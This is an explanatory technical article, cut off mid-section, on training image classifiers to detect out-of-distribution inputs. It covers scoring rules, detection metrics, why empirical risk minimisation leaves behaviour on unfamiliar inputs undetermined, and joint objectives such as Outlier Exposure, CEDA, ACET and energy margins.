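# Training classifiers to detect out-of-distribution inputs: joint objectives and the limits of empirical risk minimisation

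## Background: classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into breeds of dog or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Developers usually build one by adjusting a neural network until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. The finished network returns one of its classes for every input, including inputs that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising those inputs, so that the system can decline to classify them or hand them to a person.

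*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) gives an example from driving. An object detector is a network that draws boxes around the things in an image and classifies what is in each one. Du's detector was trained on BDD-100k, a collection of road scenes with ten labels: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. Given a picture of a helicopter, it assigned one of those labels with high confidence. It had no label for "something else", and its confidence score did not indicate that anything was wrong. The picture came from MS-COCO, a general photo collection, rather than a car's camera, so the example doesn't show how often a car would make this mistake.

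### From logits to a trained classifier

For an input x and K classes, a neural classifier computes K real numbers, the logits z₁, …, z_K. A larger logit means more support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with three classes, car, bus and truck, produces logits of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 158.5. Softmax therefore gives 0.936 for car, 0.047 for bus and 0.017 for truck. It divides all the probability among these three classes and leaves none for anything else, such as a helicopter, although people commonly read the outputs as probabilities.

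The usual measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For the picture above, the loss is 0.07 if the correct label is car and 4.07 if it is truck.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the rule of choosing, from a family F of possible models, the one with the lowest average loss on the n labelled training examples:

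f* = argmin over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss. "Risk" means expected loss, and empirical risk is the average loss over a sample, used to estimate it. Developers approximate the minimum for a neural network by changing its parameters in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on a batch of examples. Every term in the sum comes from an example of one of the K classes. Helicopters are not among them, so the rule does not specify the output for helicopters.

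### Kinds of unfamiliar input

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs from the same distribution as the labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from any other distribution. Taken literally, this makes almost any other collection of photographs OOD, since hardly any two collections follow exactly the same distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, that even the field's founding papers lacked a formal definition, and they gave one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has almost none. They apply this to inputs and labels together, so a picture of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals.

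Most writers distinguish two ways data can differ from the training set. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, as the helicopter did. In a covariate shift, the class is known but the input looks different from the training examples. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and then shown drawings of dogs.

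Formal definitions of covariate and semantic shift differ slightly. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves the relation between input and class, P(C | X), unchanged. It defines semantic shift as a change in P(C | X) that leaves P(X) unchanged. The second definition is hard to apply to the helicopter, because a new kind of object normally brings new kinds of image with it. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition that is easier to apply, in which a semantic shift changes the distribution of labels, P(Y), and P(X) changes as a result.

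The two shifts usually call for opposite behaviour. A good classifier should still label a blurred dog correctly, but the detector should flag a helicopter. In medical imaging, however, Yang and colleagues point out that developers may want a system that rejects anything unlike its training images, whatever the class. Most of the literature concentrates on semantic shift, where an OOD input is one that belongs to none of the K training classes.

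OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training classes. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of an apple from the related dataset CIFAR-100 is near OOD because it belongs to a new class but is the same sort of picture of a single object. House numbers and close-ups of textures are far OOD and generally easier to detect.

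Researchers don't always agree on which datasets are near and which are far. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, counts Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, as near OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits, while Valdenegro-Toro lists it as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that resemblance is hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD collections for it by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" on that benchmark therefore means little more than "hard". Researchers also have to check that images are OOD at all. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 images from one collection because they showed things that CIFAR-10 already has a class for.

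### Turning a score into a detector

A simple detector gives each input a score, higher for inputs that look ID, and flags every input that scores below a threshold τ. Developers usually choose τ using only ID data, so that a large share of ID inputs, typically 95%, passes. A detector is post-hoc if it computes its score from an already trained classifier without changing how that classifier is trained.

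The oldest such score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the K softmax outputs. For the logits 5, 2 and 1, it is 0.936. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, where they also showed that it is misleading at face value. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average maximum probability was 91%. They argued for the score because real digits tended to get even higher values. A threshold can use that difference to detect unfamiliar inputs even when both values are high.

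Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the maximum softmax probability with the energy, which in its simplest form is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

This is the negative logarithm of the sum underneath the softmax fraction. For the example it is −log 158.5, or −5.07. ID inputs tend to have lower energy, so the score is the negative energy, here 5.07. (The sign is easy to get wrong. Valdenegro-Toro gives the same formula but has OOD inputs receiving the lower energy, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found.)

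Subtracting 4 from every logit leaves 1, −2 and −3. The softmax outputs do not change, because the common factor cancels, so the maximum is still 0.936. The negative energy, however, drops from 5.07 to 1.07. The energy therefore reflects the overall height of the logits, which softmax discards. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. In the original example, 5 − 5.07 = −0.07, which is log 0.936. Liu and colleagues observed that ID inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels part of the signal.

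They illustrated this with two images and one CIFAR-10 classifier. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number received maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, far enough apart to place a threshold between them. One pair of images is weak evidence, but it shows the kind of difference that softmax probabilities can obscure.

The higher logits of ID inputs are better read as a regularity of trained networks than as a consequence of the cross-entropy loss. Liu and colleagues argued that training with this loss raises the logit of the correct class and so lowers the energy of the training data. The argument is incomplete because the loss depends only on the differences between logits. It is the same for the logits 5, 2, 1 as for 1, −2, −3, so it does not fix their overall height. Wang and colleagues found some support for the regularity.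 In the networks they examined, the features just before the final layer were larger in magnitude for ID images than for unfamiliar ones. They suggested that this is why the energy, which is sensitive to that magnitude, was among the most dependable scores in their comparison.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Two measures of detection recur in the literature. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when τ is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. A lower FPR95 is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

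Suppose a detector produces these ten scores:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Six ID inputs | 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 7.4, 6.2, 4.0 |
| Four OOD inputs | 7.2, 5.1, 3.3, 2.5 |

With only six ID inputs, at least 95% pass only if all six do, so τ is 4.0. Two of the four OOD inputs, at 7.2 and 5.1, score above τ, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC compares each ID score with each OOD score, which makes 24 pairs. The OOD input at 7.2 scores below four ID inputs, the one at 5.1 scores below five, and the other two score below all six. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%.

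If the lowest ID score rises from 4.0 to 5.5, the threshold rises with it. The detector then wrongly accepts only the OOD input at 7.2, so FPR95 halves to 25%. One more ID-OOD pair is ranked correctly, which raises AUROC to 91.7%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores, whereas AUROC averages over the whole ranking.

Real detectors show the same divergence. For the road-scene detector, with objects from MS-COCO as the OOD data, Du reports almost equal AUROCs of 76% with the maximum softmax probability and 77% with the energy. The FPR95s are 81% and 60%, so at the usual threshold the maximum softmax probability misses 21 percentage points more of the unknown objects. Neither score is good enough to rely on in a car, which is part of the motivation for training classifiers to minimise detection error and classification error jointly.

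A classifier can also be far too confident on unfamiliar inputs and still have a high AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the experiment with random noise, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% even though the average top probability was 91%.

Published FPR95 figures need careful reading because papers differ on which inputs count as "positive". The definition above treats ID inputs as positive, as Liu and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the ten-score example, catching all four OOD inputs means flagging every input that scores 7.2 or lower. This also flags the ID inputs at 6.2 and 4.0, so FPR95 is 33% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

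Neither measure accounts for how common OOD inputs are. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% catches 50 of the 100 OOD inputs but also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495. Only about one in eleven flagged inputs is actually OOD. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the mix, but its value carries over to deployment only if the test set has a realistic share of OOD inputs.

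### Neighbouring fields

In open-set recognition, a model must classify inputs from known classes correctly and detect inputs from unknown ones, which is almost the same task as OOD detection. The two fields differ mainly in how researchers build their tests. In open-set recognition, they usually split the classes of a single dataset, for example by training on six of the ten digits and testing on all ten. In OOD detection, they keep the training dataset whole and take the unfamiliar inputs from other datasets. When Wang and colleagues ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test, the methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

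Anomaly detection differs more. It treats everything normal as one group and does not need to tell the classes within that group apart. It may also look for changes that involve no new class, such as a scratch on a factory part. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that the training data for anomaly detection may contain some unmarked anomalies, while the other fields generally assume a clean training set.

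According to Yang and colleagues, researchers in open-set recognition discourage training on extra data from outside the known classes, because their theory is meant to bound the risk from unknown inputs in general. OOD detection has no such rule, and many of its methods train on collected examples of unfamiliar inputs.

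## Why low error on training-like data says nothing about other inputs

The training loss that ERM minimises is an estimate of the risk, which is an average over the training distribution P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) ~ P

Two classifiers that give identical outputs on every input P can produce have the same risk, because the risk is an expectation over P. If P never produces a helicopter, one classifier could label every helicopter a car while the other spreads its probability evenly over all the classes, and their risks and training losses would still be equal. More data from P would not help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the same average.

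### Generalisation bounds make the same assumption

Learning theory explains when low training error carries over to new inputs, but the standard results assume that the new inputs come from the training distribution. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate a theorem of this kind that Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989. It concerns a family of two-class classifiers that includes the true labelling, and a sample of m examples with

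m ≥ (C·d/ε) · log(1/(δε))

Here C is a constant and d is the family's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family that fits the whole sample misclassifies at most a fraction ε of new inputs from P. This guarantee holds whether or not the classifier behaves sensibly on inputs from outside P.

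Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel happens to be red. A rule that always labels the animal correctly fits the training data, but so does a rule that labels it correctly when that pixel is red and gives the opposite label otherwise. Both rules fit the data equally well, yet they disagree about every photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow.

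This is a modern form of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far equally supports "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". Goodman argued that the obvious reason to prefer "green", its simplicity, depends on our vocabulary, since people who grew up with "grue" would need a date to define "green". A neural network's architecture has the same role as vocabulary, because it makes some functions easier to express than others.

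The theorem does extend to a different test distribution if the two distributions overlap. Aaronson and colleagues measure this overlap with a weight ratio ρ, the smallest ratio of an event's training probability to its test probability, taken over all events with a test probability of at least ε. The required sample grows by a factor of roughly 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.01, the developer needs about a hundred times as many examples. If some sizeable part of the test data never occurs in training, ρ is zero and no sample is large enough. OOD detection deals with this case almost by definition. Semantic shift adds another difficulty, because the theorem measures error against a true labelling, and a helicopter has no correct label among the K classes.

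Writers on OOD detection call the missing condition the closed-world assumption. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in two senses: that the classes are the same in training and testing, and that the distribution is the same. The second is the stronger requirement, because fog on a road changes the distribution without introducing a new class. In either sense, the assumption is a condition for trusting the result of ERM, but the procedure runs the same way whether or not the assumption holds.

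### Three classifiers with the same loss

A one-dimensional example shows how much freedom remains. Let all the training data lie at two points, with the negative class at x = −1 and the positive class at x = +1. With two classes, only the difference z between the logits matters, and softmax gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Consider three choices of z:

- a straight line, 4x
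- a pair of bumps, 4[exp(−(x−1)²) − exp(−(x+1)²)] / (1 − exp(−4))
- a wave, 4 sin(πx/2)

All three equal 4 at x = +1 and −4 at x = −1, so each gives the correct class a probability of 98.2% and has a training loss of 0.018. Away from the two points, the probabilities of the positive class are as follows:

| Input x | Line | Bumps | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 81.7% | 50.0% |
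| 3 | 99.999% | 51.9% | 1.8% |
| 10 | almost exactly 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

At x = 10, the line predicts the positive class with near certainty, while the bumps give it a probability of about 50%. At x = 3, the wave assigns a high probability to the negative class. The data can't determine which of these predictions is right. Suppose x is a rescaled body temperature and the positive class is fever. Then x = 10 could be an extreme fever, in which case the line is right, or a reading from a broken thermometer, in which case 50% is the better answer.

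Real training data cover a range instead of two points, and two candidate functions may only nearly agree on it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, proved a version of the argument for that case. They consider predicting a number from n noisy measurements, where the noise has standard deviation σ and the two candidates differ by at most ε on average (in the root-mean-square sense) over the training range. Any method of choosing between the candidates from those data has a worst-case chance of being right of at most

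Φ(√n · ε / (2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation are all such methods. With ε = 0.001, σ = 0.1 and 100 measurements, the limit is 52%, barely better than guessing. With 10,000 measurements it is 69%. A large enough sample can therefore separate candidates that differ slightly inside the range, but not candidates that agree there exactly.

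Aguilar and colleagues distinguish the result above from the "no free lunch" theorems, which say roughly that no learning method is best across all possible problems. Those theorems assume an unrestricted set of possible functions, so they no longer apply if we assume that the world is smooth. The result above needs only two candidate functions, and both can be smooth.

### What determines the outputs elsewhere

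Every trained network gives some output at x = 10. The data don't determine that output, so it must depend on other choices, the most basic of which is the form of the function. Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks to reproduce sin(x) between −π and π. One received x itself and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). Both had an error of 0.3% inside that range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%.

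The second network did well because its inputs presuppose a repeating pattern, and the pattern did repeat. A ninth-degree polynomial follows the sine to within about 1% over the training range and then shoots away from it. Scored against that polynomial, the same successful predictions would have been off by 99.8%. (There was no noise in this experiment, so in principle the data did distinguish the two functions. It shows how strongly the form of the input steers extrapolation, rather than the impossibility result itself.)

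Smaller design decisions also affect a network's outputs far from the training data. Many networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer to a standard mean and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek and Whittle (2025) proved that in infinitely wide networks a single such step keeps the output bounded however far the input lies from the data, while a broad class of networks without it can produce enormous outputs. A network with bounded outputs can still be very confident. In the example above, a logit difference of 4 already means 98.2% confidence.

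The loss function favours large logits. If the family of functions is z = wx, the training loss in the example is log(1 + exp(−w)), which is 0.018 at w = 4, 0.0003 at w = 8, and keeps falling as w grows. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses linear classifiers when some linear rule classifies every training example correctly. In that case, no finite weights minimise the loss. Under gradient descent, the length of the weight vector grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles it. Its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents this convergence as the rule that selects one classifier from infinitely many with zero training error.

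The optimiser, not the loss, determines which of the boundaries that fit the training data is chosen. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, reaches a boundary whose margin is widest by a different measure of distance, and Soudry and colleagues note that using Adam also changes the outcome. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) extends the analysis to a family of descent methods. The random starting point can also matter. Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights, so if a feature is zero in every training example, its weight stays at its initial value. An input in which that feature is large then gets a logit that depends on that random value.

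Deep networks show the same growth. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) separates the logits into a direction, which determines the predicted class, and a magnitude, which affects only the confidence. Doubling the logits 5, 2 and 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, raises the top probability from 0.936 to 0.997, and lowers the loss if the prediction was right. Training can therefore keep enlarging the logits after it has stopped correcting mistakes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that the average magnitude rose during training for both ID images and images of house numbers.

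Training with a loss that holds the magnitude constant reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD collections from 49.5% to 15.7%, with the maximum softmax probability as the score. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same, and neither network was trained on outliers. Two classifiers with similar ID accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they detect OOD inputs.

But growing logits alone don't make a classifier confident far from the data. The line in the example is confident at x = 10 because of its shape. Making the bumps taller also keeps lowering the training loss, but at x = 10 they have shrunk by a factor of about exp(81), or 10³⁵, and logarithmic growth would never make up for that.

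### ReLU networks far from the data

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that almost any such network becomes arbitrarily confident if its input is scaled up far enough.

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any fixed pattern of units above and below zero, the network is a single affine function, with logits Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a. The patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this structure. The line in the example is also a ReLU network, since 4x = 4 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, −x).

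Theorem 3.1 of the paper considers an input x and its multiples αx as α grows. If V never has two identical rows, then for almost every x there is a class whose softmax probability along this ray tends to 1. The proof has two steps:

1. The ray eventually stays in one region. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions to pass through.
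2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. The class with the largest slope ⟨vₖ, x⟩ overtakes the others, and its lead over each of them grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends on the exponentials of these leads, so the probability of that class approaches 1.

The words "almost every" exclude directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) relates the result to the training data, which determine where the boundaries between regions lie. There are no data beyond the training domain to create more boundaries, so the outermost regions extend to infinity.

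The theorem does not depend on how the network got its weights, so it holds under any training objective, including one that rewards low confidence on outliers. Hein and colleagues checked this by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For ordinary networks, the median factor was 1.5 on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 on three other datasets. It was 3 × 10¹⁵ for a digit classifier they had trained to be unsure about noise, which is much better in practice but still finite. On CIFAR-100, the factor after the same training was 9.9.

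Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, does not solve the problem. It divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 1,000, the classifier in the example gives a probability of 51% at x = 10, but at x = 10,000 the probability is as high as it was at x = 10 without scaling. Scaling also lowers the probability at x = 1, where the classifier ought to be confident, to 50.1%. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because these distant inputs have the highest confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that methods working on the classifier's output cannot identify such inputs. That is slightly too strong, because the energy score, which depends on the overall height of the logits, can identify some of them. If every logit falls along the ray, the softmax probability still approaches 1, but the negative energy drops, and a threshold on it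 would flag the input.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the result to inputs in which a single feature grows while the rest stay fixed. This case matters for medical records and other tables of measurements, where one laboratory value may be wildly out of range. Under a similar condition on V, a single network again becomes certain of one class. The paper also covers groups of networks and several other measures of uncertainty, such as the variance of the members' predictions. These measures level off at a fixed value, which need not be low, because the members may settle on different classes. Once they level off, they cannot be used to tell that the input is moving still further away. The paper leaves open whether the same holds for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is common in language models.

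Hein and colleagues contrast all this with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let α now stand for the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes, maxᵣₖ Σₗ |αᵣₗ − αₖₗ|. Their Theorem 3.2 says that every class probability lies within ε of 1/K whenever

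r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + Kε))

The bumps in the example are an RBF network with γ = 1, K = 2 and α = 8.15. For ε = 0.01, the bound gives r ≥ 2.45, which guarantees a probability between 49% and 51% from about x = 3.45 onwards. The actual probability at that point is 50.2%.

The RBF network minimises the same cross-entropy loss, so its low confidence far from the training inputs comes entirely from its functional form. The drawback is that its confidence drops there whether or not the class is new, since a blurred dog and a helicopter can both be far from the training images in pixel distance.

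Hein and colleagues called getting a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem, and later work has made progress. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the last layer's fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights. As the input grows, both the average logit and its spread grow. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that they grow at the same rate, so the confidence settles at a constant below 1 that may still be well above 1/K. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a separate detector so that confidence provably declines away from the data.

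### Images live in a box

Pixel values are bounded and usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so an image with d values lies in the box [0, 1]ᵈ. This box contains no infinite rays, so Theorem 3.1 does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues say.

They tried to carry the effect over by scaling up noise images and then cutting every value above 1 back to 1. Ordinary networks classified between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images with more than 95% confidence, so confident errors are clearly possible inside the box. But these images are odd, because multiplying uniform noise by 28 pushes about 96% of the values to the maximum and leaves an almost white image. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) object to the intuition behind scaling. Magnifying a training example is the obvious way to make an outlier in one or two dimensions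 but not for images, and they ask whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as OOD at all.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of the opposite tendency in networks trained on eight datasets of images and text. As test inputs became less familiar, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches, the predictions tended to drift towards the best single prediction for someone who cannot see the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that is 10% for each. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended more on the fixed bias terms. The paper also proves a version of this for simplified ReLU networks whose inputs have length at most 1, so the proof does not contradict a theorem about inputs scaled without limit.

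The drift toward constant predictions can be useful. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant predictions are −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining, so drifting toward them favours declining. The network did decline more often as the images became noisier, although its training data contained no unfamiliar images. A standard classifier can't do this because it must choose one of the ten classes.

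This evidence bears more on covariate shift than on semantic shift, because the inputs were mostly familiar classes in unfamiliar form. The drift is also only a tendency, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

### Undetermined does not mean bad

ERM leaves a classifier's behaviour outside the training distribution undetermined. This is a matter of logic, and no experiment could overturn it. It doesn't follow that classifiers trained by ERM are bad at detecting OOD inputs, because a classifier that is confident only near the training data can also minimise the empirical risk. Whether they are is an empirical question about particular networks, optimisers and datasets.

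Tao and colleagues write that models trained with ERM are overconfident on OOD data because the decision boundary "is not conservative". Like Du, they come close to conflating what ERM permits with what training produces. The claim may fairly describe many trained networks, but it doesn't fully explain their overconfidence. ERM permits a conservative boundary as readily as any other, so something else must determine which boundary training finds.

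A model can still perform well on inputs for which a bound gives no guarantee. *Into the danger zone* (2026), a study of regression, cites a growing body of work in which trained networks generalise much further from their data than pessimistic bounds imply, and examines what assumptions about the target function make that possible. For classifiers, Pearce and colleagues note that softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% across common tests, well above chance.

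They also tried to find out why it does not do better. They trained a network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. They attributed 4.2 percentage points of the average shortfall from a perfect AUROC mainly to confident extrapolation, the failure that Theorem 3.1 describes in its extreme form. They attributed another 7.4 points to overlap, where an OOD image and an ID image have the same features in the last layer, so no score computed from those features can separate them. Extrapolation was the larger cause on the two simplest datasets, digits and clothing. The split depends on how well they estimated the density of the features, because any error in that estimate counts as overlap.

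A natural explanation for the overlap is that a classifier trained with ERM needs only the features that distinguish its own classes. Aaronson and colleagues show that a rule that depends on only a few features generalises if those features have the same distribution in training and testing, even when everything else about the inputs changes. The cat-and-dog rule that ignores the corner pixel is an example. But relying on few features makes detection harder, because a feature that the classifier ignores cannot reveal that an input is new.

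When training data leave a model's behaviour outside their range open, data from outside that range can narrow it down. Aguilar and colleagues calculated how far out such data must lie in their setting. If two candidate models differ by ε within the training range and the gap between them grows at a rate of at least r beyond its edge, they differ on average by at least ε in a strip of width √3·ε/r just outside the range. With ε = 0.01 and r = 1, the strip is only 0.017 wide, although telling the candidates apart still takes enough measurements there. The edge is obvious on a line, but in the space of images it surrounds the data in thousands of dimensions, and a developer who wants to train on examples from beyond it has to decide which ones to use.

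## The joint objective and what each version of it learns

A developer who has training outliers, meaning examples that stand in for OOD data, can add a second term to the objective. Tao and colleagues write the sum to be minimised as

R_closed(f) + λ · R_open(g)

The closed risk, R_closed, is the classification error on ID data, and it is the only quantity that ERM minimises. The open risk, R_open, is the error of a detector g in telling ID from OOD data, and λ is the weight given to detection. The classifier f and the detector g normally share all or nearly all of their layers. In several versions, g is a score computed from the logits of f.

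The number of mistakes has zero gradient almost everywhere, so in practice researchers replace both risks with smooth losses that gradient descent can minimise. They usually use cross-entropy for the closed risk. For the open risk they choose among several losses, and a trained network's score means something slightly different under each.

### One training step

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared most of these losses under a single training recipe. One step goes as follows:

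1. Draw 128 labelled ID images and 256 outliers, and compute the logits for all of them.
2. Average the cross-entropy over the ID images and the detection loss over the outliers. (Some versions also apply a detection loss to the ID images.)
3. Multiply the detection loss by λ and add it to the cross-entropy.
4. Compute the slope of the sum with respect to every weight in the network, and move each weight slightly downhill.

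Suppose one of the outliers is a helicopter, and the classifier gives it the logits from the earlier example, 5, 2 and 1 for car, bus and truck, with softmax probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The simplest detection loss is the cross-entropy against a target of 1/3 for each class. It equals 2.40 here, and its lowest possible value is log 3, or 1.10. Its gradient with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/K, or 0.60, −0.29 and −0.32 for the three classes. A gradient descent step therefore lowers the car logit and raises the other two.

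If a photograph of a car has the same logits, the ordinary cross-entropy has slopes of −0.06, 0.05 and 0.02, so the step raises the car logit slightly. Both images pass through the same weights, so if the network represents them by similar features, the two terms pull those weights in opposite directions.

### Uniform targets

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed this loss in the form

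E_ID[−log p(y | x)] + λ · E_OOD[KL(U ‖ p(· | x))]

Here U is the uniform distribution, which gives each class a probability of 1/K, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The KL term equals the cross-entropy against uniform targets minus the constant log K, so the two have the same gradients. After training, the detector uses the maximum softmax probability as its score, which should be close to 1/K for outliers.

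With the extra term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 80.1% to 80.6%, although Lee and colleagues had thought it might fall. With house numbers as the training outliers, the FPR95 on other house numbers fell from 86.3% to 0.2%. This improvement did not generalise to LSUN, a collection of scenes, where the FPR95 rose from 86.0% to 89.5%. Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, uses the same loss with a large and varied collection of natural images as the outliers.

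At about the same time, Hein and colleagues developed a similar method that they called CEDA, for confidence enhancing data augmentation. Its outliers are noise images, which make up half of each batch. Some are training images with their pixels shuffled and others are random values, and all of them are then blurred. The loss on a noise image z is the logarithm of its highest class probability:

L(z) = maxₖ log p(k | z)

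This loss is also lowest when all the classes are equally likely, but its slopes differ from those of the uniform target. For the helicopter they are 0.06, −0.05 and −0.02, so this loss pushes on the car logit about a tenth as strongly as the uniform target does. In general, the slope for the top class is 1 minus its probability, so the correction is weakest where the network is most confident. CEDA nevertheless worked on the kind of noise used in training. On CIFAR-10, the average top probability for new noise images fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest value possible with ten classes.

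The low confidence did not extend far around each noise image. When Hein and colleagues searched for small changes that would raise the confidence, they found images near the noise to which the CEDA network gave an average top probability of 98.5%. Their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), includes that search in the training step. It replaces L(z) with the worst case nearby:

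max L(u), over all images u whose pixels each differ from those of z by at most 0.3

Finding the exact maximum would be too slow, so ACET takes 40 small uphill steps from each noise image and trains on the result. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the average top probability for worst-case noise to 11.2%, even though the search at test time used 200 steps. The 40 steps per noise image make training much slower.

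ACET also helped with some real images. The FPR95 on house numbers was 78.3% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 14.6% with CEDA and 11.8% with ACET. On CIFAR-100, which is near OOD, the FPR95 was between 71% and 72% for all three classifiers.

### Energy margins

Liu and colleagues trained on the energy score itself. Their loss, as Bitterwolf and colleagues restate it, adds two penalties to the cross-entropy:

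λ · ( E_ID[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_OOD[max(0, m_out − E(x))²] )

The margins m_in and m_out are fixed numbers, with m_in lower than m_out. An ID input is penalised if its energy is above m_in, and an outlier is penalised if its energy is below m_out. The penalty is zero once an input is on the correct side of its margin, so training cannot keep reducing the loss by making energies more extreme.

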